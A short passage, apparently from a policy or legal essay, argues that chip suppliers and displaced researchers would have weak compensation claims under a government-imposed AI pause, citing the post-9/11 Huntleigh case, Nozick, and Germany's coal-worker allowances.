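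Suppliers' claims for compensation would probably fail. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the federal government took over airport security, and Huntleigh, a screening company, lost its contracts with airlines. It received no compensation because the law was directed at the airlines' duty to provide security, not at Huntleigh's property. A chip maker whose customers stopped ordering because of an AI pause would be in a similar position.

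Displaced researchers would have almost no grounds to sue, since courts don't normally treat the chance to keep working in an industry as property. On Nozick's principle, the few who fell below the normal situation would have the strongest claims of anyone in the industry. But they would be paid only if Congress wrote an allowance into the law, as Germany did for its coal workers.
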